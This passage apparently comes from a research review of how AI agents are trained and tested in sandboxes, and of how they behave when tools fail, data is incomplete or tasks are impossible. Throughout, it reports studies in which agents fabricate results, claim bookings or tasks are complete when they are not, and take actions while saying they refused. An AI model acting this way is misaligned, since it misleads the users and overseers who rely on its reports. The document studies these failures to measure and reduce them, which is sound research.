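| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

The advice to refresh restored almost all of the WebVoyager score, so the agent there could evidently refresh a page but didn't do so unprompted. The same advice failed on REAL, where the average attempt with network errors grew from 6 steps to 19 without solving more tasks. The WebVoyager agent's software already sent it to Google when it met an error, which explains why server errors lowered its score less. GPT-4o is now an old model and its scores were low even without faults, so the losses may differ in size for newer agents.

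On WebArena, network errors cut the average attempt from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because the agent quickly reported that the task was impossible. Kara and colleagues count this as failure, since they expect a person to refresh the page. But stopping early would be right in a persistent outage. The advice to refresh also tells the agent that the error is temporary, which it would have to work out for itself in real use.

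Phone agents have trouble even when nothing is broken. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) modifies the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld, a resettable phone benchmark, with 24 kinds of perturbation. Some change the display, for example by enlarging text or turning the screen sideways. Others delay or drop the agent's taps, or freeze an app. The rest interrupt the task with advertisements, permission requests or notifications. Each task gets one perturbation, the same one for every model.

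All eight open models scored lower overall on the altered tasks, by 13 to 36 points. The clean scores for two of them come from their developers' own paper. The six that Liu and colleagues ran under both conditions lost 13 to 25 points. The larger GUI-Owl-32B lost more than GUI-Owl-7B, scoring slightly higher on the clean tasks (64.7% against 63.8%) but lower on the altered ones (41.8% against 48.3%). Each model attempted each altered task only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

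Liu and colleagues found that display changes caused the largest and most consistent losses, while dropped or delayed taps usually did the least harm because agents tend to tap again. One exception was GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which lost 14 points to display changes, 20 to faulty actions and 26 to interruptions.

After a layout change, some agents tapped a button's old position dozens of times. One agent, asked to delete three recipes, pressed "Continue" on a fake security warning, then worked through pages of checkboxes until it ran out of steps, without deleting anything. Another failed to set the screen to full brightness. It correctly dismissed a notification, ended up on the home screen and declared the task finished.

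These agents rarely checked whether an action had worked. Liu and colleagues added such a check before each step for GUI-Owl-7B, without retraining it. Failures fell from 60 to 50 on the altered tasks and from 44 to 35 on the clean ones. The lack of checking caused failures even on the clean tasks, and it caused more when the tasks were altered.

Developers who test on physical phones report similar obstacles. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark on real devices where agents meet expired logins, permission requests and CAPTCHAs that sandboxes rarely contain. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) warns that high scores in controlled environments don't reliably predict performance on real devices. The Qwen benchmark still leaves out tasks that depend on a past order, a shopping cart or a bank card, because its developers can't reliably restore those conditions.

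### Why the copies don't have to be calm

People usually defend frozen copies by arguing that an agent must not practise on real accounts or other people's servers. This is hard to dispute for tasks that send messages or move money, since a failed attempt could reach a real person or empty a real account. Even harmless attempts would burden the host if there were thousands of them. Bai and colleagues' growing list of blocked sites shows that some hosts already object to automated browsing.

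This safety argument justifies using a private copy, but it is no reason to leave faults out of that copy. A developer who owns the server can make it return errors, expire a login or move a button without affecting anyone else. Kara and colleagues added faults to WebArena's private websites, and Liu and colleagues did the same on simulated phones. Tests with faults can still be reproducible, since Liu and colleagues fix the random seed so that every model faces the same faults. Building such faults does take work, and invented ones may not match those an agent will meet in use.

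Scoring is a greater obstacle. Both projects keep the original benchmarks' definition of success, which works well when the agent can get past the fault. If EchoStay's server stayed down for an entire rollout, the verifier would give the same score to an agent that explained the outage and one that claimed to have booked the room.

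## How tool-calling environments guarantee that every task can be solved

Some agents, like the one at the airline, act only by calling tools. Their environments need no pages or windows, so a language model can write everything in them, including the requests and the verifier. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the Agent World Model generator to produce 1,000 environments with an average of 35 tools each.

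### A world built to fit its tasks

People supplied only the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 used these to generate 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a clinic's appointment system. A filter kept services whose users create and change records, because a model can invent plausible orders and flights but not a useful news archive.

GPT-5 next writes ten tasks for each scenario, before the database exists. The prompt requires it to put everything needed to complete a task into a single sentence and to assume that the user has already logged in. One task is to subscribe to a 12-roll pack of paper towels rated at least four stars, delivered every two months to the default address.

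GPT-5 then designs the database around the ten tasks and fills it with sample records. It has to infer what data each task requires and include it. For example, a task that updates a product's stock needs a product with stock, a deletion task needs a record that can safely be deleted, and a search needs at least one matching record. The model then writes the smallest set of tools that makes all ten tasks possible, which takes about 2,000 lines of code.

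For each task, GPT-5 also writes a function that compares the database before and after a rollout. A language model uses this comparison and the agent's actions to assign a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

The prompt used to generate the tool code forbids error handling. A commercial hotel system would return an error message if the checkout date came before the check-in date, but a generated one may crash or accept the booking. Wang and colleagues traced 44% of the bugs they inspected in their environments to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle.

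The automatic checks mostly test whether the parts run. The database commands have to execute, and the server has to start and list its tools. If something fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. Wang and colleagues tolerate errors in up to 10% of the tables and sample records. Unlike the coding projects, which have reference patches, they don't require a working solution for each task, so they can't guarantee that every task they design to be solvable actually is.

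Some tasks turn out to be impossible. Two language models reviewed 100 of the environments; one judged that bugs blocked 14.0% of the tasks, and the other judged that they blocked 11.5%. During training, each of three Qwen3 models never solved between 24% and 28% of its tasks, though many of these may have been too hard for the model rather than impossible.

### Writing the request last

Developers can get a stronger guarantee by running a solution first, then writing a request to match it. In *Agent-World* (2026), a separate project despite its name, a language model rates how closely each pair of tools is connected: 3 if one tool needs the other's output, 2 if it could use that output, and 1 if they are unrelated. The software then takes a random walk from tool to tool, favouring strong connections, and fills in the inputs from earlier results or the database.

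For an invented hotel site, the walk might produce these four calls:

| Call | Input | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find hotels | Lisbon | Casa Azul (hotel 14) and two others |
| Check rooms | Hotel 14, 3–5 June, two guests | Room 207 at €95, room 301 at €120 |
| Create booking | Room 207, 3–5 June, two guests | Booking 881 |
| Add arrival time | Booking 881, 22:30 | Saved |

A language model drafts a request for this chain, the software runs the calls, and the model revises the request to fit the results. The request must not mention tool names or the structure of the database. The final version might be "Book the cheapest room for two at Casa Azul in Lisbon from 3 to 5 June, and tell the hotel I'll arrive at 22:30."

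The task is solvable because the four calls have already succeeded on the same starting database. The request is complete because the model that wrote it was given every input to those calls. The agent gets the hotel, dates, number of guests and arrival time from the user, and the room and booking numbers from the tools. The request is also consistent, since its dates come from a booking that went through. Someone who wrote the request before running the calls might have picked a full hotel or put the departure before the arrival.

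*ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires that every input come from the request, the starting state or an earlier result, and that the whole chain run successfully again from the start. *AutoForge* (2025) and *EnvFactory* (2026) describe similar systems that choose the tools before writing the task. *ToolVerse* first removes any connections between tools that can't be executed.

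*ToolSpace* does include some errors. Dong and colleagues connect tools by studying records of earlier agent runs, many of them on real services. If one tool returned an error and the agent then succeeded with another, they connect the two tools and keep both the error and the successful call. An agent trained on these examples can learn to try a different tool. But if every hotel service had been down, the agent would have made no successful call, so this method would have created no connection.

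### Why impossible tasks drop out of training

Suppose an impossible task gets through anyway, and the agent is asked to book Casa Azul on nights when it is full. The agent makes four attempts. In the first, it books a different hotel. In the second, it repeats the search until it runs out of steps. In the third, it falsely claims to have made the booking. In the fourth, it explains that the hotel is full and stops. The verifier checks for the requested booking, so it gives all four attempts a score of 0.

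All the scores in the group are identical, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from either the honest answer or the false claim. The task has no more effect than if it had been removed. More attempts wouldn't help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that no amount of sampling produces a signal when the chance of success is exactly zero.

More attempts help with tasks that are difficult but solvable. In the training method from *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), the agent makes 16 attempts at each task it failed in every earlier trial and five at each task it always solved. Of 112 tasks the agent had failed in all four initial trials, 70 then produced a mix of successes and failures. The agent learned nothing from the extra attempts at the other 42 in that round.

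In the setup of *Selective Rollout* (2026), about 40% of the rollouts in a training batch had zero advantage. These rollouts still count in the batch average, so they make the update smaller. This gives developers another reason to remove the tasks that produce them. The filter in *PyVision-RL* (2026) removes groups with identical rewards, as well as rollouts in which the connection between agent and environment broke. A developer who only wants efficient training may therefore discard tasks with fully booked hotels and rollouts with crashed tools without considering whether an agent should learn to handle them.

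Rewarding correct refusals would restore the training signal. If the verifier gave 1 to the attempt that reported that the hotel was full, the four rewards would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, and that attempt would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as the single success at the airline. Even a reward of 0.1 would produce that advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The verifier would have to distinguish impossible tasks from solvable ones, or the agent could earn rewards by refusing everything. One solution would be to use each request twice, with a free room in one copy of the database and a full hotel in the other, and reward refusal only when the hotel is full. The agent would also have to refuse occasionally before training could reinforce refusal. If it refused in 5% of attempts, about 81% of groups of four attempts would contain no refusal, compared with 44%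 of groups of 16.

Agent World Model's rules have the opposite effect. An agent that reads the list of tools, finds nothing suitable and declines without calling any of them gets −1, the same as for a malformed call. An agent that tries and fails gets 0. If one of four attempts declines this way and the other three fail, declining has an advantage of −1.73 and failing has +0.58. An impossible task can therefore teach the agent to call a tool even when none fits. The agent can avoid the penalty by successfully checking availability before it declines, but its reward would still be at most 0.1.

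Server errors end the rollout with a reward of 0, so the agent cannot respond to them. About 4% of rollouts ended in environment errors, and the agent's own actions triggered many of these. If a tool crashed by chance while other attempts succeeded, training penalizes the agent for a failure it did not cause. LEGO-RL avoids this by masking such rollouts.

### Simulated users and a more realistic office

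In Agent World Model, the user's request is a single sentence. The agent can't ask questions and shouldn't need to, because the sentence contains all the information the task requires. Other environments have a language model play the user. *EnvFactory* describes a system that splits a chain of tools into several turns of conversation and gives the simulated user a profile and a situation. The user's requests can be indirect or ambiguous, as real ones often are, but they still have a verified series of tool calls that fulfills them.

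A simulated user of this kind has to be fairly cooperative, informed and consistent. If the solution depends on a booking for 3 June, the user must know that date, supply it when asked and stick to it. A real guest might not know which Casa Azul they mean, or might decide halfway through to bring a child, and the recorded solution would no longer be correct.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI (2026) aim for more realism in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*. Corecraft, the first in the company's suite of training environments, simulates customer support at an online PC parts shop, with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. Experts write each task and its list of criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria that the agent's final response meets. The paper mentions simulated customers but doesn't describe how they behave.

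Corecraft's data is deliberately untidy, with conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and search tools that cut off their results without warning. When asked to find all of November's orders for a product, GPT-5.2 received ten, the maximum for one search. They went back only to 18 November, but the model reported them as the complete list. The truncated search is close to a silent failure, but these flaws are part of the fixed data, so the environment can still be stationary. Mehta and colleagues don't mention adding tools that go down.

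The expert criteria also reward some refusals. Some tasks ask whether a customer qualifies for a refund, and the right answer may be no. An agent that says so can get full marks because the criteria cover the content of its reply. Partial credit also lets an agent learn from attempts that don't finish the task. If four attempts meet two, three, three and four of ten criteria, the agent can learn from the differences between them.

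### Transfer to other benchmarks

The strongest argument for clean environments is that training in them also improves results outside them. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, and all of them improved overall on three outside benchmarks. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model, on 1,000 Corecraft tasks. The model's success rate on new Corecraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it also improved on outside tests.

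| Training | Benchmark | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent World Model, Qwen3 8B | BFCLv3 (correct tool calls) | 53.8% | 65.9% |
| | τ²-bench (customer-service conversations) | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| | MCP-Universe (real services) | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Corecraft, GLM 4.6 | BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| | τ²-bench, retail only | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| | Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

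These benchmarks mostly test whether an agent can finish a task with working tools, so the gains don't show how it would handle an outage. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test their agents with deliberately corrupted data or malicious tool output.

Their 8B model also improved unevenly on BFCLv3, gaining 14 and 21 points in the two main single-turn categories but only one point in multi-turn tasks. Both models were tested with the same pair of general-purpose functions used in training, which may have given the trained model an advantage. Its score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% in the hallucination category, which includes requests that none of the available tools can meet. Wang and colleagues think their reward for correct formatting probably caused the drop, because it encourages tool use and penalizes refusal.

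Wang and colleagues trained another 8B model on the same tasks, with GPT-5 simulating the tool results, and it did worse on all three benchmarks. This is consistent with *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), which found that leading models often get the new state wrong when one call changes several things. Both results support the earlier case for keeping the state in code and a database.

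The best evidence for Corecraft comes from Toolathlon, whose tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, are very different from selling PC parts. After training, GLM 4.6 solved 19 of the 108 tasks in all three test runs, up from 10. But Mehta and colleagues trained only one model and didn't compare Corecraft with a less realistic version, so the role of realism is uncertain. The trained model also remained weak in monitoring and operations, where none of the five tasks was solved in all three runs.

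Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found much less transfer from a single environment. They trained each small model in one of five environments, including a shopping site, a household and a grid world, and tested it in the other four. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, but the average change in the others ranged from a loss of three points to a gain of seven. One model's score on the shopping site fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training in the grid world.

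Training on a mixture of environments gave better overall results. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their 4B model, which did much worse on outside benchmarks after training on only 10 synthetic environments, gained a lot with 100, and improved further with 526.

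## What agents trained in a clean sandbox do when tools fail

Tests with working tools can't show what an agent does when one breaks. Lv and colleagues studied this in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (ICML 2026) by training agents in a sandbox where the tools worked, then breaking or altering the tools in several ways.

### Twelve tools that work

The OpenAgent study uses a database of places in Beijing, each with a name, phone number, coordinates, district and category. Lv and colleagues replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so that a model couldn't answer from memory.

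Twelve tools query the database, and the main lookups work in only one direction. A name gives coordinates, coordinates give a phone number, and a phone number gives a name. An agent that has only a phone number therefore has to find the place's name before it can get the coordinates. Other tools calculate distances and ticket prices. The tasks take one to six steps.

Lv and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on 6,050 examples and kept 880 for testing. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating solutions in which every tool call succeeded. The other learned by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning (RL) method, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for correct formatting. The test questions used a separate set of places, and none of the faults in the tests appeared during training. The RL model received a basic error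 code when a call failed in training, but since the tools worked, those errors presumably came from its own mistakes.

### Errors, empty results and changed tools

Lv and colleagues broke three tools in turn: the distance calculator, the coordinate search and the adult ticket price tool. The broken tool returned either an explicit error or an empty result with no warning, and in both cases the agent could switch to a spare tool. In another test, the error message named the replacement. In a separate test, they reversed the direction of the lookups, so that a name gave a phone number instead of coordinates, and updated the tool descriptions to match.

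The table shows accuracy at the end of training. Each figure is an average over the three tools, except in the first and last rows.

| Condition | Supervised model | RL model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original tools | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Spare tool added, nothing broken | 81.8% | 89.2% |
| Error message | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| Empty result | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Error message that names the replacement | 57.3% | 89.1% |
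| Reversed lookups | 39.7% | 43.6% |

Both models lost more than 20 points of accuracy when a tool returned an error, even though a substitute was available. Many questions don't need the broken tool, which is probably why accuracy didn't fall further.

Naming the replacement tool restored the RL model's score to almost exactly its level with a spare tool and no fault. The model could evidently use the substitute but often didn't look for it, much as the WebVoyager agent could refresh a page but needed to be told to. The supervised model gained only two points from the same advice. In a related test, the distance tool returned a message that its "mode" setting now had to be 3. The RL model repeated the call with the new setting. The supervised model took the message to mean that one of the two places was a "sub-point" of the other, and looked up a phone number instead.

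Reversing the lookups lowered the scores most, cutting both by more than half. Both models often acted as if the old order still applied, although the descriptions gave the new one. Nothing was broken in this test, so an agent that had learned only to respond to error messages would still have failed it.

A simple sandbox might exaggerate these problems, so Lv and colleagues replaced the distance calculator with a live driving-distance service and retrained both models. They found the same trends.

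### More training, less adaptation

Lv and colleagues report that both models became worse at adapting to unclear feedback as training continued. Their detailed results support the narrower claim that accuracy after an empty result improved, but less than accuracy with the original tools. Between steps 40 and 280 of RL training, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 62.5% after an empty result and from 54.0% to 91.4% with the original tools, so the gap widened from 16 to 29 percentage points.

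Another score measures how quickly a model changed course after an error. It is 1 for an immediate change and falls toward 0 as the model repeats invalid calls. The average over the three tools was 0.57 before training, 0.49 after 80 steps of RL and 0.37 after 280. The final score was higher than before training for the distance calculator, but it fell from 0.58 to 0.15 for the ticket-price tool. Later training therefore seems to have added more skill with working tools than with broken ones, but three tools are too few to show how general the pattern is.

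### An invented distance

In the hardest test, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and had no substitute. The agent couldn't answer the question, so the right response was to say that it couldn't.

In one question, the models had to find the distance between two points, but the calculator returned a message that it was not available. The supervised model claimed to have used the calculator and gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The RL model acknowledged that the calculator was unavailable, proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters", and submitted 10,000 as its final answer. In another attempt, the RL model correctly said that it couldn't calculate the distance.

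According to Lv and colleagues, this contrast was typical. The supervised model treated errors as normal results, while the RL model usually recognised the error but still tended to make up an answer. Someone who read the RL model's whole response would see that the number was a guess, but that information would be lost if software extracted only the final answer.

The untrained model refused in 12.2% of the fatal-error cases. The rate fell to 0.3% after 200 steps of supervised training and to 0.2% after 800. The RL model refused in some cases, but Lv and colleagues describe its ability to refuse as also limited.

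### Why completion pays better than stopping

Lv and colleagues suggest that the RL model makes up answers because its reward is based on the assumption that every problem has a solution. A simple calculation shows how such a reward affects whether a model tries or stops.

Suppose the airline's flight search has failed, and there is a 0.4 probability that the agent can still make the booking another way. If the booking is possible, an agent that tries succeeds 90% of the time, so the overall probability of success is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the agent earns a reward of 1 for a completed booking and nothing otherwise, trying earns 0.36 on average and stopping earns nothing. If stopping also earns 1 when the booking is impossible, stopping earns 0.6 on average and becomes the better choice.

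The agent might also be able to check whether another route exists before it decides. The table is based on the assumption that this check uses no resources and is always right.

| What earns a reward | Try | Stop | Check, then try or stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion earns 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Completion or a correct stop earns 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Completion earns 1, any stop earns 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

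If only completion is rewarded, the agent has no reason to check whether a task is impossible, because knowing wouldn't raise its reward. If a correct stop is rewarded as much as completion, checking first increases the reward by 0.36 compared with stopping at once.

Whether the agent should stop also depends on the reward for a correct stop. In this example, trying has an expected reward of 0.36 and the task has a 0.6 chance of being impossible, so stopping is better only if a correct stop is rewarded with more than 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6. With a reward of 1, the agent should stop whenever the probability that the task is possible falls below about 53%. A developer who wants the agent to attempt doubtful bookings can lower the reward for stopping.

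Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same general argument in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*: if only success is rewarded, a long shot always has a higher expected reward than a safe alternative. They give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount c between them for any safe stop, as in the last row of the table. The verifier then doesn't have to determine whether the task was possible.

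This reward can fail badly with ordinary training methods. In one experiment, a small network had to solve a maze or walk to a nearby safe square. With c set to 0.4, GRPO trained it within a few updates to go to the safe square every time, although every maze had a solution. By then every attempt earned the same reward, so GRPO couldn't correct the behavior. With a similar method, the network almost never used the safe square when c was 0.1 and always used it when c was 0.3 or higher.

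Arora and colleagues avoid this by maximising (1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E), where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of an error. The first term falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, but the model solved 3.1 percentage points fewer problems than one trained only for success. These results show that a model can learn when to stop from rewards alone, but none of the tasks involved a broken tool.

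The reward doesn't fully explain the invented distance, though. When a task is certainly impossible, trying and stopping both earn zero, so the reward gives no direct reason to prefer a false answer. Guessing can still earn a reward when a task has an answer that the agent failed to find. If the agent guesses correctly in one of a group of eight attempts and fails in the others, the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65. The RL model may also have learned to keep going after an error, because in training there was always an answer to find.

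The supervised model is stronger evidence that reward isn't the only cause. It learned without any reward, by imitating examples that contained no refusals, and it almost completely stopped refusing. Neither model had practice with tasks where stopping was right, and this may matter more than the form of the reward. Training the RL model with a reward for correct refusals would help separate the two explanations, but Lv and colleagues didn't do this.

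### Recovery and refusal as separate skills

Their remedy, *perturbation-augmented fine-tuning*, adds three kinds of altered examples to the supervised training data. In a recovery example, a tool returns an unexpected message, such as an instruction to use another tool, and the model learns the call that gets around it. In a refusal example, a fatal error is followed by an explicit refusal. The third kind changes the tools' names and descriptions. By default, altered examples make up 30% of the data.

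Lv and colleagues tested each kind alone and then all three together. The table gives the results after 800 training steps.

| Altered examples | Accuracy change when an error names another tool | Refusals after a fatal error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −45.3 | 0.2% |
| Recovery only | −3.2 | 1.7% |
| Refusal only | −36.5 | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools only | −34.2 | 2.1% |
| All three | −5.3 | 99.6% |

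Recovery examples almost eliminated the loss of accuracy when the error named another tool, but barely changed the refusal rate. Refusal examples showed nearly the reverse pattern. A model that learns to get around errors doesn't automatically learn to recognise when there is no way around them, so methods that train only on successful repairs give it practice only in recovery.

The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain because the study's summary puts the original loss from redirection at 45.3 points, while its detailed results put it at about 25 on average. The change in refusals is large enough that a similar discrepancy wouldn't matter, but the refusal examples closely resemble the test, since both involve a fatal error with no substitute. Agents may find a persistent outage harder to recognise if the tool returns the same error as it would for a brief fault.

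A model could also reach a high refusal rate by refusing too often, and Lv and colleagues don't report how often the trained model refuses tasks it could have completed. The model trained on all three kinds still did well when an error named another tool, so it can't have been refusing after every error. It might still give up too early when the message doesn't mention a substitute. Lv and colleagues applied the remedy only to supervised fine-tuning, so its effect on an agent trained by reinforcement learning is unknown.

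### Stronger models and real errors

The models in OpenAgent have 7 billion parameters, and larger models might cope better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and airline customer service. It added interface, login and tool-calling faults with a probability of 0.2, then divided each model's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them. Most models scored close to the maximum of 1. Many of them handled the technical faults better than reworded instructions.

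This is good evidence that capable models can work around occasional errors. But the ratio counts only tasks completed correctly, so a false answer and an honest report of failure lower it by the same amount.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built the RetryRealistic environment to distinguish between these outcomes. It has real files with permissions enforced by the operating system, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The agent gets eight tools and 30 tasks, each of which needs two to seven calls and has a correct answer and a planned alternative route.

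The experiment covered nine kinds of fault. After a transient fault, such as a timeout or a locked database, each retry has a 50% chance of success. Persistent faults, such as a refused permission or incomplete data, remain however often the agent repeats the call. Four models made 2,100 attempts with faults. A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one and classed it as correct, fabricated (asserting wrong or unsupported values) or an honest failure.

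| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

The more capable models recovered more often, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4 despite similar accuracy. Even a stronger model that often recovers may therefore be less honest when it fails. "Honest failure" is a generous label because it includes attempts that ended without any answer. Kaynar and colleagues didn't train the models or examine how their developers trained them, so the results can't show that clean environments caused the fabrication.

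### Failures without an error message

The four models fabricated answers far more often with some kinds of fault than with others. When a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, they fabricated an answer in 38.3% of attempts. When the operating system refused permission to read a file, they fabricated in only 15.3% and failed honestly in 78.1%. In one case, an agent received half of the rows in a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

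Incomplete data of this kind is a *silent failure*, a wrong or empty result with no error message. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 attempts with this fault, the result had nothing to shorten or distort, so the agent received it unchanged.

Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool call fail in three ways to separate the effect of the data from that of the task. The models fabricated in 35.2% of attempts after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after an explicit refusal. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated almost as often after a refusal (33%) as after partial data (37%), while DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% after partial data to zero after a refusal.

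Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated more often when they retried less. Where a persistent fault produced a visible error, agents that retried the call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of attempts, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. This doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication, since an agent that retries has already noticed that something is wrong. With incomplete or malformed data, agents almost never repeated the call and used the first result.

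In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper divide with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. They asked for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return an unusable result. Under a typical instruction to rely on the tool, the model never answered dishonestly when the tool returned a server error or timeout, but 45.3% of its responses were dishonest when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. In most of the dishonest responses in the study, the model gave an unsupported value. In a few, it cited a made-up policy as the reason it couldn't answer.

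In tests by Sethi and colleagues, cut-off results led to dishonest answers in only 3.5% of cases, a far lower rate than in RetryRealistic. The difference probably comes from what the tool left out. Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, so the model could see that it had no answer. But a model given half a sales table can still calculate a total, and nothing in the rows shows that others are missing.

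Instructions to report failures help less when the agent doesn't notice the failure. Sethi and colleagues told the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered, which cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when agents were denied permission but stayed at about 40% when data was incomplete, because agents can't report missing rows they haven't noticed.

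Outside supervision was also less effective when data was incomplete. In RetryRealistic, a stronger model watched the agent after any error, and software checked the figures in the agent's final answer against the tool results. These measures reduced the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with incomplete data. The stronger model never intervened in 224 of the 324 attempts with incomplete data. The software check has a similar limit, because a total calculated correctly from half the rows still matches the tool results. Catching that error requires an independent way of knowing how many rows there should be.

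## What agents do when information is missing or instructions conflict

An agent can lack information it needs even when every tool works and no error message appears. A customer may ask an airline to cancel "my flight" when she has booked two, or the booking system and the confirmation email may give different dates. Researchers call it *abstention* when an agent stops before a critical action, either to refuse or to ask for clarification, because acting on the request as given would be impossible or wrong.

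*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each faulty task with a nearly identical one that the agent should complete, so that an agent can't get full marks by refusing everything.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes. The two versions in a pair differ only in the request, the stored data or the tools, and that difference makes acting wrong in one of them. *Paired accuracy* is the share of pairs in which an agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts fails every version on which it should abstain, and one that always refuses fails all the others, so both score zero. An agent that can't tell the versions apart and acts with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

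GPT-5.4 wrote the tasks based on requests in eight existing benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Software then ran a complete solution to each should-act task and rejected the pair if the solution failed. Half of the benchmark is therefore known to be solvable, like many training tasks, and the other half consists of spoiled versions of working tasks. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed.

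The table lists the eight categories and the paired accuracy for each, averaged over the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested. An agent can detect the first five problems from the request and the list of tools, but can discover the last three only after starting work.

| Category | Example | Paired accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing parameter | "Send the patient's record", with no patient named | 51% |
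| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | Fly out of Paris on the day of arriving there | 33% |
| High stakes | Post my salary details to the company's Slack channel | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 67% |
| Tool failure | A necessary tool always returns an error and has no substitute | 56% |
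| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Emergent risk | "Clean up my temp folder", where the files turn out to be marked critical | 55% |

If the request for the patient's record named the patient, the agent should look her up and send the file. Without the name, the agent still has the address and a working email tool, but it would have to guess which record to send. It should ask which patient the user means, because it can't take back a medical record sent to the wrong person.

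Conflicting constraints are requirements that no plan can satisfy together. For example, if a traveller asks for a nonstop flight to Lisbon with a two-hour stop in Madrid, the agent should point out the contradiction. The Paris example is less clear, since a traveller could land in the morning and leave that evening. Liu and colleagues exclude cases in which a user knowingly overrides a default, such as sending a message despite the usual policy, because rewarding refusal in those cases would encourage agents to object to any unusual request.

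One task tests how an agent handles conflicting evidence. The user has a slide deck that should be the approved 2024 draft of some privacy legislation, and asks the agent to check the file's own data, confirm the version in a registry of reports, and write a briefing. The file's data gives the year as 2024 but the registry lists 2025, so the agent should report the mismatch and ask which source to trust. In the matching task, where the agent should act, both sources would give the same year and the agent would write the briefing.

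### Checking both actions and words

Two checks determine whether an agent abstained. Software searches the log of tool calls for critical actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A language model, GPT-5.4, then checks the agent's final response, but not the log, for a refusal or a request for clarification. On a should-abstain task that involves a critical action, the agent passes only if it took no such action and also refused or asked for clarification.

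Either check alone would miss some failures. The log can't distinguish a deliberate refusal from an agent that stalled, and a judge that reads only the response can't tell that the agent has already sent the money. Together they separate four outcomes:

| Outcome on should-abstain tasks | Share of attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Took no critical action and said it was stopping | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action but didn't say it was stopping | 17.8% |
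| Went ahead without objection | 19.7% |
| Took the action, then said it had refused | 2.6% |

About half of the tasks require only information, such as a report or a verification, and no critical action, so their scores depend on the judge alone. Of the 115 attempts in which an agent acted and then said it had refused, 17 were on these tasks and counted as successes. The judge's verdicts closely matched those of human reviewers and of judges from two other model families, though they may be less reliable in borderline cases.

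### Better at acting than at stopping

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o had the lowest at 33.0%. Each model attempted each task once, so differences of a few points between models don't mean much.

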